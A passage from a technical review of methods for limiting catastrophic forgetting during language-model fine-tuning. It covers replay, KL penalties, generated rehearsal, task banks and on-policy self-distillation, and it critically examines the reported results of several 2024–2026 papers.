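The correlations compare each model's predictions with its own behaviour on 40 categories of questions that were not in the training data. All four models became better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. The training was not meant to change how inclined Llama was to answer "yes", yet its gap changed by 0.27 on average.

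Blandfort and Pawar conclude that when the fine-tuned Llama describes itself, it is partly describing the model as it was before fine-tuning. A correlation of 0.93 is consistent with this because correlation ignores a constant error. If a model predicts gaps of 0.10, 0.30 and 0.50 and the real gaps are all 0.27 higher, the correlation is still 1. A team should therefore test the model again after fine-tuning and report the average error as well as the correlation.

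Training again on the new measurements may not make the labels accurate, because it can change the behaviour again. Suppose the original model answers "yes" 83 times out of 100, and training it to predict 83 lowers the rate to 70. Training the original model to predict 70 instead might lower the rate to 66. The labels become accurate only if a further round leaves the behaviour unchanged, and Blandfort and Pawar ran just one round.

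Part of the apparent gain in self-knowledge can also come from a change in the model's behaviour. On a test of demographic bias, the correlation for Gemma's self-predictions rose by 0.41. A forecast based only on other models' behaviour also improved, by 0.12, because Gemma had become more like them.

The skill did not generalize much either. Another version of the training taught models to predict a property of their next response, such as its second word. Llama's accuracy on this task rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its descriptions of its general tendencies rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

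### Training a model to report on internal states

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small models to detect changes that the researchers made to their activations. They computed a vector for a concept such as "satellites" by subtracting the model's average activations for unrelated words from its activations for that word. They then showed the model ten sentences, added the vector to the activations at one of them, and trained the model with LoRA to give that sentence's number. The labels stay correct as training changes the model, because the researchers add the vector to the current model's activations each time and know which sentence they added it to.

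The researchers did not simply ask the model whether it noticed anything, because adding a vector to Llama 3.1 8B raised the probability of "yes" by the same amount when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater.

The largest gain was in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, which went from locating 9.6% of the changes, about the level of chance, to 60.6%. Its MMLU score fell from 49.1 to 46.7. For the 8-billion-weight model, the results depended on whether the researchers always changed the same layer of the network during training or varied it:

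| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Changes located | MMLU | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8% | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| Same layer, random vectors | 10.0% | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| Same layer, concept vectors | 22.7% | 61.8 | 75.2 |
| Varying layer, concept vectors | 28.3% | 67.7 | 74.0 |
| Varying layer, concept vectors, model also names the concept | 21.4% | 68.6 | 76.4 |

WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge a modest drop on MMLU when they always changed the same layer, but conclude that the training does not reduce general ability. That conclusion is too strong, because a fall from 69.6 to 61.8 is a relative drop of 11%, which would count as major forgetting under CapTrack.

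The unchanged scores in one condition are not good evidence that training preserved the model's original capabilities, because the model did not learn the task. Its accuracy at locating changes fell to chance. It also scored 10.0% on a second task where chance is 50%, so the training run or its evaluation may have failed.

The best evidence for their conclusion is that varying the layers and concept vectors produced the largest gain in locating changes and lowered the MMLU score by only 1.9 points. But MMLU and WinoGrande both ask the model to choose among given options, and fine-tuning often damages written answers more than these choices. This training rewarded answers made up of a number, sometimes followed by the name of a concept, so a loss would be more likely to show up in tests such as IFEval or a long conversation.

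## Replaying old behaviour, including behaviour the model generates itself

If a team fine-tunes a model only on examples of a new task, nothing in the loss discourages the model from losing an older ability. Replay adds that pressure by mixing examples of old behaviour into the training data. The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how heavily the old behaviour counts. Many teams never choose $\lambda$ directly and just decide what share $p$ of the training text should be replay. The average loss is then $(1-p)L_{\text{new}} + pL_{\text{replay}}$, which amounts to $\lambda = p/(1-p)$ apart from the overall scale. A 1% share corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 0.01, and a $\lambda$ of 10 to a share of 91%.

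Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, recommend 1% as a rule of thumb. They fine-tuned models with 41 million to 1.27 billion weights on 12 kinds of text, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on the general web text used in pretraining. The rise fitted the formula

$$\text{rise in loss} = \frac{A\,D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

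where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of tokens of new data, and the other letters are constants fitted to each kind of text. Replay therefore has the same effect on forgetting as a larger model. For scientific papers $B$ is 544, so 1% replay is equivalent to making the model 6.4 times as large.

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% replay prevents forgetting, but their formula implies that the benefit depends on the fine-tuning text. Ignoring the small constant $E$, 1% replay removes about 96% of the rise in pretraining loss for mathematics exercises, 75% for scientific papers and 51% for Wikipedia. Replay usually helps most when the text differs most from the pretraining data, which is also when forgetting tends to be worst.

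### Next-token replay and the KL penalty

The simplest replay loss treats old text like any other training text and raises the probability of each token in it. The alternative is to keep a frozen copy of the original model, run this copy and the model being trained on the old text, and penalise the KL divergence between their predictions at every position. Martin Marek and colleagues compare the two losses in *Forgetting in Language Models*.

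When the original model wrote the replay text, both losses push the weights in the same direction on average:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{new}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\left[\log P_{\text{old}}(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{old}}\left[-\log P_{\text{new}}(x)\right]$$

The first term doesn't depend on the new weights, so training can't change it. The second is the ordinary next-token loss on text sampled from the original model.

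Next-token replay is noisier than the KL penalty. Suppose that at some point in a text the original model gives token A a probability of 0.7 and token B a probability of 0.3, and that fine-tuning has not yet changed the model. The KL penalty compares two identical predictions, so it has no effect. Next-token replay uses only the token that came next in the text. If that was A, training pushes A's logit up with a gradient of size 0.3, and if it was B, training pushes A's logit down with a gradient of size 0.7. These pushes cancel on average, since $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.3 \times 0.7$, but each one disturbs the model a little. The same noise can make a model drift when it trains on its own samples.

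If the replay text comes from somewhere else, even the averages differ. Suppose A comes next only 20% of the time in that text:

| Source of the replay text | Push on A's logit from next-token replay | Push from the KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | +0.3 or −0.7, averaging 0 | 0 |
| Another source | −0.5 on average | 0 |

When the replayed text comes from another source, next-token replay teaches the model to write like that source. The KL penalty still has no effect on an unchanged model, because it compares the model's predictions on the text with the original model's instead of training the model to predict the text.

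The KL penalty also protects rare continuations better than sampling does. If the original model gives a token a probability of 0.001, a sample will usually not contain it, but the KL calculation includes it every time the context appears. The penalty requires the original model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position, so a team has to either run the original model during training or store a large number of probabilities. Marek and colleagues reduced this overhead by making each replay batch a quarter of the size of the new-task batch.

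### Rehearsal without the original data

*Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) traces rehearsal to a 1995 paper by Robins and credits Shin and colleagues (2017) with using a generative model to produce the old examples. Generated examples are attractive for language models because most developers don't release their training data.

Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, produce such examples in three steps:

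1. The base model sees two examples of an old task and writes a new example in the same form.
2. The latest fine-tuned model writes its own answer to the new question, which replaces the base model's answer.
3. A clustering program groups the results by content, and the researchers keep those nearest the centre of each group.

The base model writes the questions because fine-tuning on narrow tasks tends to weaken a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. The examples for the first step came from 1% of the old training data.

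They trained Llama 2 7B on five tasks in sequence, including summarisation and translation, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference. Averaged over three task orders, the results were:

| Training data | Backward transfer |
|---|---|
| New task only | −42.39 |
| With 1% of the old examples | −4.02 |
| With 10% of the old examples | −3.02 |
| With generated examples | −0.79 |

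The generated examples reduced forgetting more than real ones did, apparently because the model had written the answers. Forgetting also fell when Huang and colleagues kept the real questions and replaced only the answers with ones written by the latest model. Generated questions are mainly useful when a team has few old ones.

They also tested general abilities with Alpaca 7B, an assistant trained on the Alpaca collection of chat prompts. After the five tasks, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 21.1% to 8.8% without rehearsal, but only to 19.7% with rehearsal on examples generated in the style of Alpaca and the earlier tasks. Its MMLU score fell from 41.0% to 34.1% without rehearsal and to 37.1% with it. Rehearsal thus prevented about nine tenths of the loss in chat quality but less than half of the loss on exam questions, which the generated examples resembled less.

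In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had models answer old questions again and kept the answers that scored best. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the eight tasks from TRACE, with replay equal to 10% of the new data. Backward transfer was −0.65 with the model's best answers, −1.37 with the stored reference answers and −3.47 with the model's worst answers, so answers the model wrote itself are not always good for replay.

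These figures need checking, however. In a variant that selects answers by the model's own confidence, the reported scores for Qwen3-8B are exactly 2.58 points higher than those for Qwen2.5-7B on all eight tasks. In the main version, they are exactly 2.08 points higher on five of the eight. Two different models are very unlikely to produce such uniform gaps, so the paper adds little to the evidence from Huang and colleagues until somebody repeats the experiment.

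### Replay text from a start token

Marek and colleagues used neither stored examples nor task descriptions. In their smallest demonstration, a transformer with 2 million weights learned four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. The researchers then repeated the sequence, but before each new task they froze a copy of the model and sampled old problems from it for replay. This time the model forgot none of the earlier tasks. This is an easy case, because the model had been trained only on these problems and could reproduce them in their original form.

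A second experiment, closer to practice, used a model with 205 million weights, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and then fine-tuned on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Fine-tuning stopped when the loss on unseen mathematics began to rise. The weight $\lambda$ was set to 10, far larger than the 1% rule implies. The model forgot least with the KL penalty, which worked about as well on text generated by the model as on real pretraining text. Next-token replay was only slightly worse. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot much more of the general text.

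Generating replay text is harder with a finished assistant. Developers usually train assistants only on the replies, so an assistant may be unable to write realistic user requests, and nobody has a set of prompts that covers everything it learned. Marek and colleagues therefore gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the token that marks the start of a document. The model produced text resembling its pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial, an essay on the history of Cinderella and the first lines of a Python program.

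They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting as the fall in average accuracy on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests. For comparison, they tried replay text from the training data of OLMo 3, a different model whose data is public. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either kind of text. Next-token replay of the OLMo data caused more forgetting than no replay.

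The last result fits the example with tokens A and B. Next-token replay trained the model to imitate a second unfamiliar body of text besides the Verilog, whereas the KL penalty only trained it to keep its old predictions about that text. The two losses agree on average on the model's own text, and the researchers attribute the KL penalty's remaining advantage there to its lower noise, which matters more because their batches were small.

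The experiment's text resembles web pages, so it gives the model little practice in assistant behaviours such as following format rules, refusing harmful requests or holding a conversation. The multiple-choice tests would not detect a loss in any of these.

### When the model has no room left

Replay cannot prevent forgetting if a model has no spare capacity. Marek and colleagues pretrained small models on a mixture of English and Spanish, then fine-tuned them on Spanish with a KL penalty to protect their English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. Another model, with 6 million weights and pretrained on 100 billion tokens (about 17,000 per weight), could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Changing the strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, only changed how much English it lost in exchange for Spanish.

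Published estimates of a language model's capacity range from 2 to 4 bits per weight. Even at 4 bits, the 6-million-weight model could store at most about 3 megabytes, and its 100 billion training tokens contained far more information than that. In further runs, strong penalties prevented small or heavily trained models from reaching the target loss on Spanish within 100 epochs. Every model reached the target with weak penalties, but forgetting was severe.

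This could matter in practice, because developers train some small models on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight to make them cheap to run. However, Marek and colleagues inferred spare capacity from model size and pretraining, without measuring how much information their models had stored, and long pretraining may also make a model harder to fine-tune for other reasons. Better evidence for the capacity explanation is that, among models they pretrained to the same loss, the larger ones forgot less. Even so, adding replay reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Replay also allowed faster training at a high learning rate without the usual extra forgetting.

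### Task Banks

A team that prompts the model with only a start token can't direct replay towards the abilities it cares about most. Cho and colleagues therefore give the model a list of old tasks, called a Task Bank. Each entry describes a task and its format, sometimes with a few examples. In their main experiments, the bank contained MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag (choosing the most likely continuation of a passage) and BoolQ.

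Before training, a frozen copy of the model receives a description from the bank. In the published prompt, the copy has to write a new question with four options and indicate the correct one. A program checks that the options are all different and that the answer is one of the permitted letters, but nobody checks whether the answer is right. The team then mixes the generated questions with the new examples and fine-tunes the model in the usual way.

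The experiment on Chinese social-media posts described earlier used this procedure. Accuracy on the four tasks outside the bank was:

| Task | Original | New task only | With generated replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 87.70 | 81.60 | 88.00 |
| WinoGrande | 60.94 | 55.40 | 61.20 |
| PIQA | 83.59 | 79.60 | 84.25 |
| SVAMP | 32.03 | 30.30 | 35.10 |
| Mean change | | −4.34 | +1.07 |

Replay prevented a loss on all four tasks, but the apparent average improvement of 1.07 points comes mostly from SVAMP and falls to 0.41 points without it. The original score on SVAMP is surprisingly low for simple arithmetic, and a smaller model from the same family scored 78% on it in another of the experiments. The larger model may often have reached the right answer but written it in a form the scoring program could not read, so replay may have improved the format of its answers rather than its arithmetic.

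Cho and colleagues next split the bank into two halves and trained three models on 1,024 medical questions. Retention on the four outside tasks was higher with the whole bank than with either half:

| Model | Better half | Whole bank | New-task gain given up with the whole bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.28% | 88.70% | 0.45 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.96% | 93.28% | 0.60 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.02% | 96.01% | 0.28 points |

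The last column compares the whole bank with training on medical questions alone. The half that worked better varied by outside task, so a team that doesn't know which abilities its model is likely to lose has a reason to replay a broad range of tasks.

The researchers also let each model choose two of the four entries in the bank. When the 4-billion-weight model was given a description of the medical task and some examples from it, its choice led to Retention of 95.69%, compared with 92.94% for random pairs and 93.42% when it was given only the bank. The same information gave the two smaller models no advantage over random choice. This is weak evidence that a model can predict what it will forget, because the researchers tested the choice on a single new task, and four entries allow only six pairs, so a model could do well by chance.

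In the failed pilot mentioned earlier, Qwen3-1.7B had proposed new entries for the bank. Accuracy fell by 4.5 points on the medical questions and from 78.3% to 19.5% on SVAMP. Part of the SVAMP loss was due to formatting, because the program could not extract a final number from 303 of the 512 answers, up from 92. The pilot had no comparison run with the original bank, so the proposed entries may not have caused the losses.

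### What replay costs

Replay takes up training time, and when the number of examples is fixed, it also displaces new material. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on 256 examples and replaced 59 of them with replay. For the replay examples, the model answered existing questions instead of writing its own. The gain on medical questions fell from 1.17 points to 0.49, while the largest loss on any outside task shrank from 1.56 points to 0.68. Retention rose from 94.3% to 96.5%. These differences are small. With 512 test questions, the lost medical gain is three to four questions per run, and the researchers did only two runs.

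Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replaying general web text can help a model learn the new task instead of slowing its learning. In models with 150 million weights, replay made the new data up to 1.87 times as efficient. In models with 8 billion weights, it raised success at navigating websites by 4.5% and accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. The benefit was greater when the pretraining data had included less text from the new task.

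Replaying a small share of old training data can be enough to protect a specific capability. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studies a reasoning model with 9 billion weights that repeated training on the same solutions had made fragile. Its accuracy fell by 36.1 points in a harsh round of further training, but by only 3.8 points when its earlier training texts made up 6.25% of each batch.

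### Larger models and longer sequences

Most of this evidence comes from small models and short training. Apart from the Verilog experiment, *Forgetting in Language Models* uses models with far fewer than a billion weights. Cho and colleagues used models with at most 4 billion weights and mostly studied a single round of fine-tuning.

In *Jupiter-N Technical Report*, Drayson (2026) used replay on a much larger scale. A Nemotron model with 120 billion weights was trained to speak Welsh and work in a computer terminal, with the model's own answers and some of its original post-training data mixed in. Its GSM8K score rose from 93.6% to 94.0%, and its IFEval score without step-by-step reasoning rose from 79.9% to 81.0%. There was no comparison run without replay, so it is unclear how much replay contributed, especially since one epoch of LoRA at a low learning rate may have caused little forgetting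 anyway.

Trial runs on a version with 4 billion weights were less reassuring. Fine-tuning without generated replay lowered IFEval from 88.7% to 86.1% and GSM8K from 85.8% to 81.7%. With replay, IFEval recovered to 88.2%, but GSM8K was still only 81.1%. The generated answers were to chat and instruction prompts, which may explain why they didn't help with mathematics, though Drayson also changed other settings between runs.

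Long sequences of updates are harder still. In *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model memorise 100 sets of questions and answers one after another. Before each new set, the latest version of the model generated 300 replay sequences from a single token. By the end, a model with no protection against forgetting answered 1.2% of all the questions, and the best single method they tried reached 8.1%. The score rose to 34.9% when they combined generated replay with penalties on changes to predictions and important weights, and merged a new set of LoRA matrices into the model after each task.

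The number of samples was likely too small. In two of the three datasets, the model had 9,900 earlier answers to remember before the last set, so 300 sequences could cover at most 3% of them. Each version of the model also learned from the previous version's output, so it probably inherited gaps where that version had already forgotten answers. The task is also unusually demanding, since knowing one arbitrary answer doesn't help the model recall another.

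### Rare abilities and copied errors

Like any finite sample, generated text can easily miss a rare ability. The KL penalty can't fix this, because it only compares the two models on texts in the set. *Replay on Demand* (2026), which adjusts the amount and content of replay during training, also needs a pool of text that covers whatever the team wants to keep. With substitute text for a Qwen model, it still reduced forgetting substantially, but the loss on that text predicted task performance less reliably.

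Replay also preserves the original model's mistakes. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that generated answers can reproduce them, and a KL penalty preserves confident false answers as strongly as true ones. This is a particular problem when teaching a model to say "I don't know", because the original model's replay text may be full of the confident guesses that the training is meant to remove. A team could delete or correct those guesses before training, but the replay text would then have the same risks as any filtered sample.

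## Using the model or its earlier self as the teacher

Replay trains a model on examples of how it used to write, but a model that has drifted can make mistakes that never occur in those examples, and replay doesn't train it to correct them. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) writes its own answers, and another model (the teacher) scores them token by token. The teacher can be the model as it was before fine-tuning, which can protect or restore old behaviour, or a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, which can teach a new task.

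### How on-policy distillation works

Thinking Machines describes a cycle of four steps:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.
3. A program scores each token by the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's.
4. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The updated student then writes new answers.

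Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France in lower case. Fine-tuning has weakened the student's habit of following such rules, and the teacher is the original model:

| Token the student wrote | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.80 | 0.02 | −3.69 |
| capital | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| paris | 0.30 | 0.90 | +1.10 |

Most of the correction applies to the capital letter. RL would give the whole answer a single grade, so training would need many such grades to identify the wrong token. The average total score per answer, with its sign reversed, is KL(student‖teacher), so training lowers this divergence.

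SFT on stored teacher answers never corrects the student's mistakes. It also raises the probability of every stored token, even when the student and teacher already agree. This causes the noise that may have lowered Qwen3-32B's IFEval score. In on-policy distillation, a student identical to its teacher gets a score of zero on every token, so the scores don't push it away from the teacher.

The teacher rarely scores behaviour that the student has dropped, because that behaviour rarely appears in the student's answers. Any KL estimate based on the fine-tuned model's answers has the same limitation. Many versions of the method therefore compare the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at each position. This detects that the student has stopped opening with a greeting, but not changes in what it would have written after one.

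Thinking Machines traces the idea to DAgger, a 2010 algorithm in which a teacher evaluates the situations a learner reaches. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), by Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, applied the idea to language models with a separate teacher.

### The earlier model as guardian of old behaviour

Thinking Machines wanted an assistant that knew its internal company documents and still followed instructions. It trained Qwen3-8B, which was already trained as an assistant, on these documents. To limit forgetting, it added chat prompts from Tulu 3 to the training data, with answers written by Qwen3-8B itself. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well.

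| Model | Internal questions | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70–30 model after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Making chat data at least 30% of the mixture preserved most of the ability to follow instructions, but the IFEval score fell below the original during training with every mixture. Thinking Machines then used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher and had the 70–30 model answer Tulu 3 prompts. This brought the IFEval score back to within two points of the original.

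The distillation prompts were unrelated to the company, so the model can't have learned more about the documents from them. Yet its score on internal questions rose by five points, which Thinking Machines calls positive transfer. One explanation is that the model had stored some facts it failed to produce when asked, and that better chat behaviour helped it produce them.

The final model scores 38 points higher on IFEval than the documents-only model. Replay accounts for 34 of those points, though it also lowered the score on internal questions by seven points. Distillation added the other four. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and distillation's four-point gain is suggestive but not conclusive. Applying distillation to the documents-only model would have been a harder test of whether the earlier model can repair serious damage.

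Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to that in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chemistry questions, tool use or medical questions, without replay, then distilled from the original model on general prompts. The models kept their new skills almost unchanged but regained only part of what they had lost. Chemistry training lowered the IFEval score from 74.3% to 35.3%, and distillation raised it only to 52.9%. Averaged over six older benchmarks, distillation recovered 56% of the loss after chemistry, 81% after tool use and 45% after medicine. More distillation might have recovered more, but a team shouldn't count on reversing large losses after fine-tuning.

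### Protecting language while a model learns to retrieve documents

The earlier model can also act as the teacher during fine-tuning instead of after it. Fu, Katevas and colleagues tried this in *Can Generative Retrievers Learn Semantic IDs Without Forgetting How to Speak?* (September 2026). They studied generative retrieval, in which a model answers a search query with a short code that identifies a document. This task is unusually damaging to a language model because the codes use new tokens and nothing in the training loss rewards ordinary language. In one run, the perplexity of Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text rose from 32 to 6,956 within 25 updates.

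The SpeakGR method adds a second loss to the retrieval loss. At each step, the student continues ordinary prompts in natural language. The second loss is the KL penalty used in replay, applied to these new continuations and restricted to the original vocabulary.

The results below are for Qwen3-0.6B on a collection of about 320,000 documents. Recall@10 is roughly the share of queries for which the model ranks the right document in its top ten.

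| Training | Recall@10 | KL from the original | Perplexity | Same top token as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0 | 32 | 100% |
| Retrieval only | 63.9% | 8.10 | 53,967 | 0.1% |
| With next-token replay | 59.0% | 8.67 | 32,933 | 28.6% |
| SpeakGR | 63.5% | 1.52 | 88 | 46.2% |
| Adaptive SpeakGR | 65.0% | 1.73 | 106 | 43.2% |

Across three models and two document collections, SpeakGR cut the KL divergence by 81% to 94%. Retrieval sometimes got worse, and one model's Recall@10 on one collection fell from 74.0% to 65.8%.

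The adaptive version recovered most of that, reaching 72.9%. It multiplies the weight of the penalty, $\lambda$, after every step:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t \exp\!\left(\eta\left(\frac{K_t}{\epsilon} - 1\right)\right)$$

Here $K_t$ is a running average of the KL divergence, $\epsilon$ is its target, and $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight grows when $K_t$ is above the target and shrinks when it is below. Fu and colleagues also cap the adjustment and ignore small deviations. The strictest target led to worse retrieval and higher KL divergence on unseen text than moderate targets did.

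Even with SpeakGR, the model's most likely next token matched the original's less than half the time, so the method "preserved" the model only by comparison with near-total collapse. Also, half of the protective prompts came from the same Wikipedia collection as the test text. Fu and colleagues measured drift in language, and caution that limiting it does not guarantee that abilities such as mathematics or programming survive. Perplexity is also a poor measure of preservation. In one run with a Gemma model, it improved from 102 to 88, although the model agreed with the original's top token only 56% of the time.

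### Two methods called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning

An earlier version of the model can't teach a task it never learned, but it may be able to do the task when given an example answer. Two methods, both called Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT), use this ability to make the model its own teacher.

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang et al., 2024) has the model rewrite the training data before ordinary SFT. The model receives each question with its reference answer and writes its own response. For mathematics, a program keeps the rewritten response only if its final answer matches the reference, and otherwise uses the original. The student never receives corrections to its own mistakes, so this is off-policy training, though on text that suits the model.

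Rewriting the answers still helped. Training Llama-2-7B-chat on function calls lowered its accuracy on school mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5% with the original answers, but only to 29.1% with the rewritten ones. The rewritten answers also taught the new task slightly better (36.6% against 34.8%). The loss was larger when the model was trained on mathematics and tested for safety. The share of safe responses to prompts designed to bypass its refusals fell from 88.9% to 54.8% with the original answers and to 65.6% with the rewritten ones, so rewriting recovered only about a third of the loss.

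The 2026 method, by Shenfeld and colleagues, keeps the student writing. Each training example consists of a prompt and a demonstration by an expert:

1. The student sees only the prompt and writes an answer.
2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, sees the prompt, the demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way. It reads the student's answer and gives its probabilities for the next token at every position.
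3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's, typically 1% to 5% of the distance.

The last step lets the teacher benefit from what the student has learned. Training was stable but gave worse results when the teacher was frozen at the start, and it was unstable when the teacher was always identical to the current student.

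The method depends on the demonstration improving the teacher without moving it far from the original model. On tool use, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems without a demonstration and all of them with one in its prompt. The teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT on the demonstrations. According to *RL's Razor*, the closer target should cause less forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues derive their method with KL(student‖teacher), but in practice KL(teacher‖student) at each position worked best, so the results don't depend on the KL direction used in the derivation.

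| New task | Method | New task | Six older benchmarks | IFEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Original model | | 65.5 | 74.3 |
| Chemistry (32.1 before) | SFT | 66.2 | 53.4 | 35.3 |
| | SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 66.8 |
| Tool use (42.9 before) | SFT | 63.2 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
| | SDFT | 70.6 | 65.4 | 71.9 |
| Medicine (30.1 before) | SFT | 35.5 | 60.2 | 56.6 |
| | SDFT | 40.2 | 65.4 | 72.3 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on every task, and its average benchmark score fell by at most one point. However, its IFEval score fell 7.5 points after training on chemistry. When one model learned all three tasks in turn, it kept the earlier skills with SDFT, but with SFT it lost each skill once training on the next task began.

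The SFT results are probably worse than they need to be. Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings for each method by its score on the new task, which favours aggressive training. Joshi and colleagues also considered old abilities when choosing settings, and their Qwen2.5 model of the same size lost little of those abilities when it was taught chemistry with ordinary SFT. SDFT's advantage in preservation may therefore be much smaller against well-tuned SFT.

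SDFT can also teach facts. After training on questions about natural disasters from 2025, the model answered 89% of new questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid, it scored 98% after SDFT and 80% after SFT. The teacher needed both the article and the answer in its prompt; with the article alone, the score was 75%.

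A small model may be too weak at using the demonstration to be a good teacher. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with 3 billion parameters, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT because the student has to generate answers during training. The student can also pick up the teacher's phrases, such as "Based on the text", and use them when it has been given no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

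### Teaching with feedback instead of demonstrations

A team without expert demonstrations can provide the teacher with feedback on the student's own attempt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) calls its version SDPO. The student tries to solve a programming problem. The teacher then receives an error message, a failed test or another, successful attempt by the student, and uses it to score the original attempt.

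They also ran a direct comparison with SFT. For this baseline, the original model with feedback in its prompt wrote complete solutions, and the student learned from the successful ones in the ordinary way. The starting model was Qwen3-8B:

| Test | Original | SFT on the teacher's answers | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (the new task) | 27.9 | 42.7 | 48.8 |
| IFEval | 83.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
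| Difficult user requests | 14.0 | 11.2 | 12.3 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 8.9 | 11.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 62.5 | 61.9 | 62.9 |
| Mean of the four older tests | 43.5 | 41.4 | 42.4 |

On-policy training clearly helped with the new task, but it preserved original capabilities only one point better than SFT on average, and SFT did slightly better on IFEval. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that on-policy methods avoid catastrophic forgetting, but the SFT baseline mostly avoided it too. The exception is creative writing, where the relative drop was 35% after SFT and 19% after SDPO. On CapTrack's scale, these drops would be catastrophic and major, respectively.

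On science and tool-use questions, the answers of a model trained with SDPO were also less than a third as long as those of a model trained with the RL algorithm GRPO, and usually more accurate. Hübotter and colleagues interpreted the absence of "Hmm" and "Wait" as a sign of more efficient reasoning.

### When the teacher already knows the solution

In mathematics, the same shortening hurt performance. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used SDPO to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on a broad set of mathematics problems. When the teacher's prompt included full solutions, the student's score dropped by about 40% on the 2024 AIME and by about 15% on an easier competition. Training with GRPO on the same problems raised scores slightly. Self-distillation therefore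 damaged the model's ability in the subject it was being trained on.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the loss of expressed uncertainty. The teacher has the solution in its prompt, so it gives low probability to words that express doubt. Suppose the student gives "Wait" a probability of 0.1 after an uncertain step, while the teacher gives it 0.001. If the student writes "Wait", the token's score is ln(0.001/0.1), or about −4.6. Training thus discourages the student from checking its work, although it won't have the solution on new problems.

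On 100 problems, the model without help wrote an average of 13,054 tokens per answer, including 183 uses of ten words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". With the full solution in its prompt, it wrote 1,873 tokens and used these words 9 times, so their rate per token also fell by two thirds.

They then fine-tuned copies of the model on 800 correct answers of each kind. Training on the unaided answers lowered the 2024 AIME score only from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the answers written with the solution in view lowered it to 20.2%. Because all the training answers were correct, filtering for correctness would not have prevented the loss. But the two kinds of answer differed in length by a factor of about six, so the experiment can't determine whether the score fell because the answers expressed less doubt or because they showed less working.

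Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the words. Kim and colleagues penalized the ten words during GRPO, even in correct answers. The model's answers became shorter and its scores fell, though by less than under SDPO. Suppressing the words can therefore lower scores, but it may not explain the whole drop under self-distillation.

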